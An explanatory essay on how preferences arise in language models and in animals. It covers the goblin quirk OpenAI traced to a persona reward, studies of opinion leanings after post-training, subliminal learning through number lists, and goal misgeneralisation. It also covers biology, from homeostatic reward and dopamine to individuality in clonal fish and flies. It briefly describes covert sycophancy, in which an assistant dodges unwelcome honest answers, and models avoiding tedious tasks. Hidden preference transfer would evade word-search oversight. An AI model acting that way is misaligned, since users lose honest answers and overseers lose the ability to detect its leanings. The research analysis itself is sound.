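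This didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures rose again. OpenAI then found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had selected a personality called Nerdy, whose prompt asked for a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many as the average response elsewhere.

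To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers that the model had given to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". One reward, meant to encourage the playful Nerdy style, stood out because it had unintentionally favored the answers with these words, giving them higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets.

The company applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions of goblins became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it, which the formula does not predict for a setting with no reward. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred. It may then have spread further because developers reuse models' answers as examples for fine-tuning. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls,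 ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, to avoid such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (quoted in *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, The Decoder).

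Fine-tuning can teach the same habit without any reward. For *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers had a small Qwen model answer 10,000 ordinary requests under a prompt that required every answer to mention a goblin, and kept only the answers that complied. In one, a user asks for the time in Perth and the answer mentions "the ancient wisdom of the goblins".

The goblins were a verbal habit, like Gemma's frequent use of "plea", and OpenAI did not test whether its models would choose goblins over something else. Its account also doesn't describe retraining the same model without the reward, which would have been the most direct proof that the reward caused the habit. But it does include measurements for most steps of the explanation, from the reward scores to the spread beyond the Nerdy personality. The habit came from training for that personality, which GPT-5.5 never offered.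 Someone who had studied only GPT-5.5 would have found no instruction or commercial motive that explained the habit, and might reasonably have called it emergent.

### Training on a known mixture of opinions

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* controlled which opinions went into the training, whereas OpenAI had to work backwards from a quirk. The researchers compared two groups of Americans at a time, such as Democrats and Republicans, or groups that differed in education or religion. They used survey questions on which the two groups' majority answers differed. For each comparison they built 11 training sets, with one group's share of the answers ranging from 0% to 100%.

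The experiment used three base models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Supervised fine-tuning first taught each model to answer with the number of an option. Two further methods could follow. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the chosen one more probable than the rejected one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several answers and favours those that score better than the rest. The five training paths were fine-tuning alone, fine-tuning then DPO, fine-tuning then GRPO, and fine-tuning followed by both methods in either order.

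The researchers reworded some of the questions 25 times for the training sets and held back the others. On the questions that the training covered, the models' leanings were generally stronger than those in the data. A model trained on 70% Democratic answers, for example, would tend to agree with Democrats more than 70% of the time. The pattern remained when the researchers used the full probabilities, so it was not just a result of always taking the most probable answer, which would also exaggerate a majority. The exaggeration largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, although they still leaned towards whichever group had supplied more of the answers.

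The leanings also carried over to questions the training had not covered, but the effect was weaker and levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the answers. A model can therefore acquire an opinion on one subject from training on others. One plausible reason is that pretraining has already taught the network which opinions tend to go together, so a few hundred answers are enough to indicate what kind of person is speaking. This explanation would fit the persona selection model, but the study did not test it.

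#### Preferences that are hard to remove

The training method affected the result more than the base model or the groups compared did. Training that ended with GRPO exaggerated the leanings less than fine-tuning alone or training that ended with DPO. The researchers suggest that GRPO provides little training signal when a model's sampled answers all agree, because they all receive the same reward.

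The same limitation may help explain why some leanings were hard to undo. In tests on Llama with party opinions, a second round of supervised fine-tuning on a balanced mixture returned models to near neutrality, however partisan they had been. DPO on a balanced mixture changed them little. Some models whose training included GRPO could not reach neutrality with any mixture. The reward formula roughly predicts this, since a reward for the opposing view can't help a model that never expresses it.

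A preference may persist even after training reverses it. Some models had leaned Republican after their first stage of training and Democratic after their third. When the researchers trained these models further on Republican answers, 83% of their Democratic answers flipped. The same training flipped only 28% of the Democratic answers from models that had leaned Democratic after both stages. Two models with the same current opinions can therefore differ in how easily further training changes those opinions, and testing only the finished models would not reveal the difference.

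In a final experiment, Llama models with opposite leanings answered 5,000 questions from each of three sources: mathematical word problems, a broad academic exam and puzzles about ambiguous sentences. The researchers then fine-tuned smaller models on those answers. With each source, the smaller models took on some of their teacher's leaning on party, education or religion, even though none of the training material asked for an opinion on these subjects.

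### Preferences passed on through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger version of this, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and tests how far the effect extends. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats.

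Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in the open model Qwen2.5 7B they found it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. The leading explanations again involve shared weights. When the concept of cats is active in a teacher model, the model picks slightly different digits, and training a student to reproduce those digits may also make "cat" a more probable output.

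Nief and colleagues produced the effect with more animals but found it fragile. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on, whose size is called its rank. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. With the best rank and the same background prompt in training and testing, this rose to 50.4%, but with an empty prompt in testing it was about 13%. With a prompt naming ChatGPT in both stages, the student mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers, but the same student mentioned them in only 0.9% when tested with Qwen's own prompt.

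Subliminal learning disappeared when the researchers adjusted all the weights instead of using an add-on. A preference for dolphins never transferred, and neither did any preference they tested in Llama 3.1. This makes subliminal learning an unlikely source of preferences that 20 models share across many prompts. But OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether the same explanation applies to the GPT models. Subliminal learning would also be hard to guard against, because OpenAI could look for goblins by searching for the word, but a word search would not detect a preference transmitted through lists of numbers.

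### Rewarding a behaviour does not settle what a system wants

Rewards make a behaviour more likely, but many different wants could lie behind it. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might care about red barns, or it might equally have come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from the owner. Nobody can tell these wants apart as long as there is a barn to paint and an owner watching.

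Researchers call the resulting failure goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its trainers rewarded. The standard example comes from experiments that Lauro Langosco and colleagues published in 2022 using CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end of the level, so heading for the coin and heading for the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the trained player still ran and jumped competently, but it often went past the coin to the end of the level.

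The supplement compares this with human reproduction. Natural selection favoured people who had children, yet few people rush to donate to sperm and egg banks. The comparison supports only the conclusion that knowing what was rewarded is not enough to predict what a system will pursue in other situations. We can't tell from it which of the possible wants a language model has acquired, or whether it has acquired any. The player in CoinRun, for example, may have had only a habit of moving right.

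For language models, the problem starts with the rewards. An assistant that earns high scores for helpful answers could have learned to help people, to please them, or to write whatever graders tend to like, and in most conversations all three lead to the same behavior. The behavior might differ in the covert sycophancy that Wang and colleagues describe. An assistant that had learned to avoid displeasing people would have a reason to avoid a question because the honest answer was unwelcome, while one that had learned to help would not.

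### Dull work and free time

Two of the preferences that Wang and colleagues found still need explaining. Models avoid tedious work, and they favour "leisure" questions, which call for the kind of reflective writing they produce when free to choose. Wang and colleagues argue that neither preference is an obvious product of training, since companies reward models for doing tedious tasks and solving users' practical problems. The goblin case suggests that a reward could still be responsible. But the likely explanations make different predictions, and none easily accounts for both preferences.

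#### Human complaints

People complain about data entry far more often than they praise it, so a character built from human writing might well dislike it too. This would explain why the aversion appears in models from ten different companies. It could also explain why the aversion is stronger in more capable models, if they reproduce human attitudes more faithfully. The aversion would have to survive post-training that rewards dull work, but the reward models' leanings towards freedom or love also survived a great deal of training.

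Complaints explain the models' choice of leisure less well. People writing about their free time presumably write more about sport and holidays than about silence, stillness and imperfection, which were among the models' favourite subjects.

#### Pressure on length

Developers sometimes penalise long answers, so a model might avoid 160 temperature conversions because the answer would be long. Wang and colleagues reject the simplest form of this explanation because they compared tedious and creative tasks of equal length. Models that always reason before answering also widened the gap between the two kinds of task, partly by choosing longer creative tasks, which a general dislike of length would not produce.

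Rewards could still teach a model to avoid long tasks only when mistakes are easy to detect. A program could check the answers to the tedious tasks, but it could not easily check whether a joke about an acronym is correct. Suppose a model converts each number correctly 99% of the time and earns a reward only if the whole list is right. It would succeed on 80 numbers about 45% of the time and on 160 only 20% of the time. Such training could teach the model to take the shorter list, and people would call the result boredom. The more capable models may have had more of this training, which would fit the trend, but Wang and colleagues did not vary how the tasks were graded.

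#### Persona

The aversion could belong to the assistant character. Wang and colleagues doubt this because a helpful assistant should be willing to do dull work. But helpful people also find filing dull, and the assistant has other human traits that nobody planned, such as talking about "our ancestors".

Personas can change which tasks a model picks. Gilg and colleagues found that telling a model "you adore cheese" shifted its choices towards tasks about cheese, and that their internal preference score closely tracked these shifts. A model told that it adores alphabetical order would probably sort more words. This would show that the aversion depends on the character, but it wouldn't explain how the ordinary assistant came to have it.

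#### A pull towards likely text

Training rewards a network for giving high probabilities to the text it sees, so a model might favour tasks whose answers it already finds probable. This fits the leisure result almost by definition, because the researchers derived those questions from what models had written freely. It would also make the models' preference for reflection easier to explain, since they would be choosing to write what they were already most likely to write.

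The same pull towards likely text should make models like tedious work, such as converting a long list of temperatures. Once a network has worked out that 68 degrees Fahrenheit is 20 degrees Celsius, the next few tokens are almost certain, whereas a crossword clue could continue in many ways. The pull may therefore contribute to leisure-seeking, but it doesn't by itself explain an aversion to tedium.

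#### An experiment that would separate the causes

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) provide a useful model for such an experiment. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 32B on different versions of invented articles and reports about why people use chatbots. The versions described the same 1,625 situations, such as a researcher surveying a field, and differed only in the motive they gave the users. Users mostly wanted to help others in one version and to exploit them in another.

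Kumar and colleagues then measured the models' preferences with Wang and colleagues' method, in which a model must carry out the task it picks. The original model preferred tasks that benefited the user over tasks that benefited somebody else by 1.57 on the study's scale. After the model was trained on articles about exploitative users, the gap fell to 0.15. The articles contained no instructions about which tasks to prefer. The pattern was less clear in a second model, OLMo, but the study shows that researchers can change one feature of the training text and look for its effect on revealed preferences.

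To study tedium, researchers could write matched stories about clerical work in which the narrator finds it dull, satisfying or unremarkable. They would fine-tune copies of one base model on each set and give all the copies the same brief training in answering multiple-choice questions, since base models otherwise tend to pick the first option. They would then train the copies with rewards, penalizing length for half of them. Within each half, some copies would get credit for each correct item and others only for a perfect list. Each version would need several runs to distinguish real effects from chance differences.

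| Possible cause | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Human complaints | Stories with bored narrators increase the aversion, and stories with contented ones reduce it, before any rewards |
| Pressure on length | The aversion is stronger in copies trained with the length penalty |
| Risk of mistakes | The aversion is weaker in copies that earn credit for each correct item |
| Persona | The same copy avoids dull work as an assistant but accepts it as a patient archivist |
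| Pull towards likely text | A model chooses the question whose answer it already found more probable, even when both questions concern the same subject |

For the last test, one author would have to write all the questions, because models may prefer questions written by other models. The other tests would be most informative in combination. For example, if stories about contented clerks removed the aversion when a model played an archivist but not when it played the assistant, the corpus would supply the attitude and the persona would determine whether the model acts on it.

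## What does biology say about where wants come from?

The company that trains a language model supplies its rewards, but a wild rat's own brain has to determine which events are worth repeating. Biologists can explain fairly well how this works for food, water and warmth. They know much less about how animals come to want things that no sense organ detects, such as the good opinion of others. Genes and upbringing also don't explain all the differences between animals, because animals with the same genes and almost identical surroundings still grow up with different habits.

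### Drives and set points

Bodies keep quantities such as temperature and blood sugar close to an ideal level, known as the set point. In older models, any departure from the set point triggers a correction, as in a thermostat. These models explain shivering, but not how a hungry rat learns where to find food. Theories of reinforcement learning explain how the rat learns this, but they assume that food is rewarding without explaining why. They can also become circular if they define reward as whatever animals seek, then use reward to explain what animals seek.

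Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined the two approaches by defining reward as a fall in the body's distance from its set points. They first define a drive,

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where hᵢ is the present level of one bodily quantity, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m control how steeply the drive grows with distance. The reward for an outcome is then

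reward = D before − D after.

If there is only one quantity and n is twice m, the drive is the squared distance from the set point. Suppose the set point for energy is 100 and a piece of food is worth 10 units. At a level of 80, the drive is 20², or 400. The food raises the level to 90 and cuts the drive to 100, so the reward is 300. At a level of 95, the drive is 25, and the same food takes the animal past the set point to 105, where the drive is again 25, so the reward is zero. An animal already at 100 would get a reward of −100, which amounts to a punishment.

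The formula also implies that animals should avoid risk. At a level of 80, a guaranteed 10 units of food brings a reward of 300, while an even chance of 20 units or nothing brings either 400 or zero, an average of 200. The formula implies that needs compete as well. If n is 4 and m is 2, an animal that is also 20 units short of water gets a reward of about 153 from the same 10 units of food, about half what it would get if it were not thirsty. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which hunger suppressed sexual behaviour and a shortage of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus.

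They prove that an animal which maximises these rewards also keeps its body as stable as possible, provided that it gives less weight to later rewards, which is called discounting. Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so an animal that nearly starved and then recovered would earn the same total as one that ate regularly. Discounting favours the animal that reaches its set point quickly and stays there.

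#### Acting before the need arises

Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory, which dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, also held that animals act to reduce their needs. Critics objected that animals often act before they have any need. In one experiment, researchers presented animals with a distinctive cue and then injected them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature, every day for eight days. The fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day they presented the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal.

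The animals had learned to warm themselves before the alcohol took effect. Hull's theory could not explain this, because warming early moves the body away from its set point. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animal learned the same response. Warming early causes a small deviation at first, but the total deviation over the following hours is smaller than if the animal waits for the alcohol to take effect.

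Another objection to Hull was that food injected into a vein is not rewarding, although it reduces the need for food. Similarly, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates the benefit of food or water from taste and other sensations in the mouth, before either affects the body, and that this estimate serves as the reward. This would explain why animals work for saccharin, which tastes nutritious but isn't. Once the animals could drink, however, they stopped after the same total amount of water whichever route it took, so it was the water itself, rather than its taste, that satisfied them.

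A fall in drive doesn't explain why animals keep eating very tasty food when they are full, so Keramati and Gutkin add an extra reward that doesn't depend on need. The addition is reasonable, but it means that reward in their theory is not only a fall in drive.

Most of the support for the theory comes from simulations that reproduce known results, which show that such a mechanism would work but not that brains use this formula. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, a 2023 study, links the theory to the brain more directly by applying it to dopamine responses to salt, which depend on both the taste and the animal's need for sodium.

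It is also unclear whether bodies contain set points at all. A lake can stay at the same level for years because as much water flows in as out, without anything in the lake representing the right level. Some biologists think body weight and similar quantities settle in the same way. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. That is enough for predicting behaviour, but the difference matters more for deciding what an animal wants, because a level at which the body happens to settle need not be a goal.

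On either description, an animal starts life with a few needs and acquires many more wants by learning. A light that reliably comes before food becomes rewarding in its own right, as money does for people. Researchers have given artificial agents drives of this kind, as in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*. The theory explains curiosity less well, because no bodily shortage obviously causes it.

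### Wanting without liking

Keramati and Gutkin treat reward as a single quantity. Experiments on dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons, suggest that being drawn to something and enjoying it are separate processes.

In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine produced pleasure, and Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that they did too. Repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more sensitive, so if dopamine produced pleasure, addicts should enjoy each dose more and perhaps get by on smaller ones, which nobody considered an accurate description of addiction.

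To test the theory, Berridge needed a measure of pleasure that didn't depend on how hard an animal would work for something, so he used facial reactions. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. As *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains, the experimenter puts the liquid directly into the animal's mouth, so the animal doesn't have to approach the food or even choose to swallow it. The amount an animal eats, by contrast, reflects both enjoyment and motivation.

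When researchers destroyed dopamine pathways with a toxin, or blocked dopamine receptors with drugs, they changed how much the animals sought and ate, but the animals' facial reactions to tastes did not appear to change. Pleasure seems to depend more on the brain's opioids. Keramati and Gutkin cite studies in which drugs that block opioids weakened rats' reactions to tasty food and led people to rate it as less pleasant. The two systems aren't fully separate, since opioids also raise dopamine levels.

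Robinson and Berridge call the pull towards a reward "wanting" and the pleasure of getting it "liking". They put "wanting" in quotation marks because it "need not have a conscious goal", as they say in a passage quoted in *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder*. The sight of a cigarette may trigger "wanting" in someone who has decided to quit and doesn't expect to enjoy smoking. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* contrasts this with ordinary desire, in which a person wants something in particular to be the case. The smoker's desire to quit is an ordinary desire, and "wanting" can override it.

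Edmund Rolls, a neuroscientist, doubts that the division is so deep. His *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* proposes that genes specify certain rewards as goals, and that this explains both why an animal works for a reward and why it responds emotionally on getting it. It would make sense for the two to go together, since an animal that liked food but never sought it would starve. But a single genetic specification could still build two separate mechanisms, and the experiments with toxins and drugs are about those mechanisms.

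Keramati and Gutkin raise a different difficulty for Robinson and Berridge's theory. In formal versions of the theory, a cue's pull equals its learned value multiplied by the animal's present need. The animals' temperature was still normal when the alcohol cue appeared, so their need was zero and the cue should have had no pull. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the theory cannot explain why the animals warmed themselves, though they say this reading of the theory is their own.

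If a rat can be drawn to something without enjoying it, or enjoy it without being drawn to it, we can't infer much from a reward signal about whether a system desires anything. A training algorithm can use rewards to adjust a language model's weights without being drawn to anything or enjoying anything, and the finished model can keep answering questions without receiving more rewards. If there is something like "wanting" here, it would have to be in the model that training produced. The internal direction that Gilg and colleagues used to switch Gemma's choices is a candidate, but their experiments give no reason to think that the model likes what it chooses.

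### How could genes specify a concern for status?

The body has sensors for temperature and thirst, so genes can create a drive by connecting a sensor to the brain's reward system. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the AI company SSI, raised the problem of wants without sensors. He argued that a taste for a smell is easy to understand because a smell is a chemical, and genes can connect the sensor for that chemical to dopamine neurons. But people also care about how others see them, which no sensor can detect. The brain has to infer it from glances, remarks and missing invitations, using concepts it learned after birth.

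Sutskever considered and rejected the idea that evolution might have created wants by making activity at certain locations in the brain rewarding. Brain regions are mostly in the same places from person to person, which would make this possible. However, some children have had half of their brain removed, and the regions that would have been there developed in the other half. Patel added that in people born blind, another sense takes over the visual part of the cortex, and it would be surprising if they didn't want to be liked.

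The puzzle depends on Sutskever's belief that concern for social standing is inborn. He points out that this concern is very reliable, even among people with unusual mental conditions. But a learned want could be equally reliable. Every baby depends on adults and presumably gets more food and comfort from those who are pleased with it, so approval could become rewarding, just as a light that predicts food does.

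This alternative also has a problem, because learned rewards usually fade when they stop leading to anything. In the experiment with thirsty animals, pecking at a key died away after the key stopped delivering water. Yet many adults still care about the opinion of strangers who will never feed them. That makes it more plausible that something inborn maintains the concern, though it doesn't show what.

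#### A flinch and a predictor

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, proposes that the brain has two systems. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the inborn drives through circuits that genes specify in some detail. The learning system, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts out random and learns over a lifetime. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Adam Marblestone, a former neuroscience researcher at Google DeepMind, compares the learning system to an artificial neural network.

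The two systems need some way to communicate because the steering system has to respond to concepts in the learning system. Otherwise, people would fear only the spiders in front of them. But a person's concept of a spider is a pattern of neural activity with no label, and no gene could specify in advance which neurons will be involved.

On Byrnes's account, the steering system has its own crude vision, which can detect something small and dark scuttling towards the body and cause a flinch, but cannot recognise the word "spider". A group of neurons elsewhere, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch from the learning system's signals. Each real flinch provides the correct answer, so the neurons come to respond to whatever tends to be active just beforehand, including the concept of a spider. Their output can then trigger the reaction, which is why someone who hears that there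 is a spider on her back shudders without seeing it.

Genes would have to specify only the flinch and a predictor that learns when to expect it. The predictor can find the concept wherever it forms, so the proposal avoids the objection that ruled out Sutskever's GPS idea. Byrnes adds that when a spider appears, the brainstem forces attention onto it so that the predictor learns from the spider. Otherwise, if the person were daydreaming about Taylor Swift, the predictor might connect the fright with her.

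Marblestone gave Patel a social example in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He imagined being embarrassed if the AI researcher Yann LeCun heard him explain LeCun's theory badly. None of his ancestors ever met LeCun or heard a podcast, but if simple inborn cues of friendliness or status trigger reactions in the steering system, a predictor of those reactions could learn to respond to LeCun, podcasts and anything else the learning system associates with those cues.

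Byrnes needs further steps to get from there to a wish to be liked. He suggests that seeing, hearing or thinking of another person activates a signal in the steering system, which turns attention away from one's own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second. Any feeling the cortex represents in that moment is likely to be the other person's, and the steering system can respond to it as the other person's feeling. A friend's pleasure would be rewarding, while an enemy's would be unpleasant.

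He thinks this circuit is especially active at moments such as eye contact, when the friend is often thinking about the person looking at her. Wanting a friend to be pleased would then lead to wanting her to be pleased with oneself, without any gene having to refer to social standing.

#### How much of this is established

The evidence is best for the simplest parts of Byrnes's account. Almost all animals treat members of their own species differently from everything else when they mate, fight or care for their young, so they must have some way to detect them. The alcohol experiment shows that an animal can learn to produce a bodily response when a cue predicts that the response will be useful. Neither fact shows that people come to care about status in the way he describes.

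Byrnes regards the two systems, the inborn detectors, and the learned predictors as "rock-solid". He feels fairly good about the roles of attention and empathy, but considers the specific circuits he proposes for compassion and status "oversimplified at best". He can only guess where in the hypothalamus the signal for another person might be. To find it, he suggests locating an inborn face detector, tracing its connections and testing their targets one at a time. Marblestone thinks Byrnes has an answer to Sutskever but still calls the work "very speculative". The third version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), released in May, is still a preprint.

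Companies that train chatbots faced a similar problem, since there is no sensor for helpfulness, and they addressed it with reward models trained on human judgements. But the people making those judgements already understand what a helpful answer is, while a brainstem circuit that causes a flinch has no concept of a spider. Byrnes's proposal is more ambitious because it tries to explain how crude signals could produce sophisticated wants. Crude signals should also produce errors, such as a fear of harmless centipedes.

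### Same genes, different animals

Inborn drives and reactions explain what members of a species have in common. People usually attribute differences between individuals to genes and experience, so clones raised in identical conditions should behave alike. *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions* (Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf, 2017) tested this on the Amazon molly, a small, all-female fish that reproduces by cloning.

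The researchers took newborn fish from one clonal line and placed some directly into separate compartments, four to a tank. Sponge walls blocked the view but let water through. They kept other fish in groups of four for the first 7 or 28 days, then separated them. When the fish were seven weeks old, the researchers put each one into an empty round tank and measured how far it swam in five minutes. They tested every fish four times, on alternate days.

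Among the 31 fish isolated from birth, consistent differences between individuals accounted for about 30% of the variation in distance. The rest came from changes in the same fish between tests. Having company early in life made no detectable difference. In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Bierbach and colleagues acknowledged that they had assigned body sizes to the wrong fish, an error commenters on the website PubPeer had pointed out. Reanalysing the data with the correct sizes did not change the main findings.

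The conditions were not perfectly identical. The fish could smell their neighbours through the water they shared, and each may have found food in slightly different places. Small differences like these could also grow, because a fish that happens to find food while exploring may explore more and so find more food.

Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues photographed 26 cloned fish every three seconds for 11 hours a day during their first ten weeks to find out when differences in behavior begin (*The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, 2022). On the first day, differences between individuals already accounted for about 65% of the variation in hourly swimming speed. Those differences predicted how the fish behaved ten weeks later, and they widened as the fish grew.

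This suggests that much of the cause lies before birth. The fish had eight different mothers, but differences between mothers did not help explain the fish's speed. The cause could be chance events in the embryo or chemical changes that affect how genes work. Laskowski and colleagues also couldn't rule out an event in the few hours between birth and the first recording. The cause may affect more than swimming. Scherer, Ehlman and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments*, counted 2,522 offspring of such clones and found that the mothers differed consistently in offspring size and brood size.

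These fish had no choice to make, and a fish that swims a long way doesn't necessarily prefer swimming. An experiment on fruit flies tested something closer to preference. Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues (2021), in *Collective action or individual choice*, let flies walk into either a bright or a dark arm of a maze, and about 70% chose the bright one. The same figure would result if 70% of the flies always chose light, or if every fly chose it 70% of the time. They found that individual flies had stable leanings, but each choice was still partly unpredictable.

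#### Wiring that varies by chance

In 2020 Gerit Linneweber and colleagues published an experiment in *Science* that traced one such leaning to the brain. They placed each fly between two black stripes on opposite sides of an arena, with water keeping it from reaching either. The flies walk back and forth between the stripes, some along a narrow, straight path and others wandering widely.

Each fly's habit was stable, with correlations of about 0.75 between tests on different days, but it was not hereditary. The researchers bred from the three pairs with the straightest paths and the three pairs with the widest, and the two sets of offspring behaved alike. Strains inbred for 20 generations varied as much as ordinary flies.

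The researchers then examined a group of neurons that connect the two sides of the fly's visual system. As the brain develops, each neuron sends its fibre to one of two areas, and interactions between neighbouring cells determine which area, partly at random. The group ranged from 22 to 68 neurons, and many flies had more fibres in one of the areas on one side of the brain than on the other. Among 103 flies, those with more lopsided wiring tended to follow straighter paths (r = −0.67 between asymmetry and wandering), with asymmetry accounting for about 45% of the variation in wandering.

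By itself, this correlation would be suspect, because the researchers compared 36 measures of behaviour with 37 measures of anatomy, or 1,332 pairs. But they also ran experiments that got closer to establishing a cause than most studies of individuality do. When they silenced the neurons, the correlation vanished. When they covered one eye of flies that wandered widely, which is another way to make visual input lopsided, the flies walked straighter.

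Later experiments suggest that flies carry such leanings into other situations. *Individuality across environmental context in Drosophila melanogaster* reports that tethered flies in flight also showed some individuality in their responses to stripes over two days. According to *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks*, flies walking on a ball each keep a preferred direction for days to weeks.

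### Turning for no outside reason

Even in unchanging surroundings, a single fly's behavior varies from one moment to the next. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) asked whether this variation is just noise. According to *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, Maye's team tethered flies inside a blank, evenly lit white cylinder and continuously measured their attempts to turn left or right. For comparison, other flies could steer by a single black stripe or by a uniform pattern.

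Maye and colleagues found that the timing of the fly's turns resembled a Lévy flight, in which clusters of short intervals alternate with occasional very long ones, and the pattern looks similar over short and long periods. If the turns were simple noise, each would be independent of the last, like the clicks of a Geiger counter. Many animals search for food in a Lévy-like pattern, which can be more efficient than wandering at random when food is scarce. Nothing in the white cylinder could have produced the pattern, so it most likely came from the fly's brain.

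These turns are spontaneous in the sense of unprompted, and they show that an animal's brain can start behaviour without a stimulus. They are not evidence of a want, because the fly had nothing to turn towards. The result also does not rule out prior causes, since a fully deterministic process can produce irregular sequences.

### What chance contributes to a preference

The experiment with flies between stripes suggests that chance in development affects the strength of an inclination more than its object. All the flies were attracted to dark stripes, as fruit flies generally are, but chance wiring influenced how directly each one headed for them. Similarly, a fly that favours the dark arm of a maze has an unusual preference in a choice that all flies face. None of these experiments found an animal that wanted something wholly foreign to its species.

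Genes may also control how much development varies by chance. Mellert, Williamson and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Control of Neurodevelopmental Robustness in Drosophila*, studied another group of variable neurons in flies and found that a particular gene had to be active for the variation to occur. The neurons varied more in old laboratory strains than in strains recently taken from the wild. Bierbach and colleagues suggest that variety may be useful to a mother whose offspring are clones, because some of them may then suit whatever conditions arise. The variety may equally be an unavoidable side effect of building a complicated animal.

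How far this applies to people is uncertain. TheScienceBreaker's *What makes us different*, a summary of the stripe experiment for general readers, argues that chance plausibly contributes to human individuality. It gives two reasons: human brains develop by the same cellular processes, and identical twins raised together still differ. But twins also have different friends, illnesses and accidents, and researchers cannot raise them in isolation to measure the effect of these differences.

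A leaning that comes from chance wiring is as close as biology gets to a self-originated preference, because its strength doesn't depend on an earlier preference, an instruction or a reward. It is an odd kind of self-origination, though, because the fly didn't cause the accident in the embryo any more than it caused its genes.

Neural networks also begin with some randomness, in their starting weights. Researchers can study its effects more cleanly than in fish by training several networks on the same text in the same order and varying only the starting weights. If the finished models preferred different subjects, neither the text nor the rewards could explain the difference.

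## How do people come to want things no bodily need explains?

People want to finish crosswords, collect stamps and hear the same song again, though none of these activities feeds them or keeps them warm. Chance wiring can make one fly head for a stripe more directly than another, but it doesn't explain these wants. According to Hull's drive-reduction theory, such wants must be learned through association with food and comfort. A 1950 experiment with monkeys suggested that this could not be the whole explanation.

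### Puzzles without food

Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer put a mechanical puzzle made of latches into the cages of rhesus monkeys. The monkeys got no food for opening it, but they kept taking it apart and got better at it over about two weeks. Later, putting food in the puzzle tended to disrupt what they had learned.

Hull's followers could reply that the monkeys had once got food by handling things, and so handling had become rewarding by association. But a reward learned that way should have faded, and these monkeys carried on for days without earning anything.

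Harlow's team proposed that monkeys have a "manipulation drive". Other psychologists proposed a drive to explore, and the list had no clear limit. Inventing a new drive for every activity an animal enjoys only renames the activity. These drives also differed from hunger because they didn't arise from a bodily shortage or stop once one was relieved.

Robert White offered a simpler explanation in 1959. He argued that exploring, handling objects and playing all express a single motive to deal effectively with one's surroundings. He called this motive effectance. Harvard University's *Robert Winthrop White* contrasts this emphasis on competence with the psychoanalytic theory of the time, which focused on sex and aggression. According to Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019), the psychologist Robert Woodworth, who took the word "drive" from machines such as the automobile, had written of the "pleasure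 of being a cause" before White.

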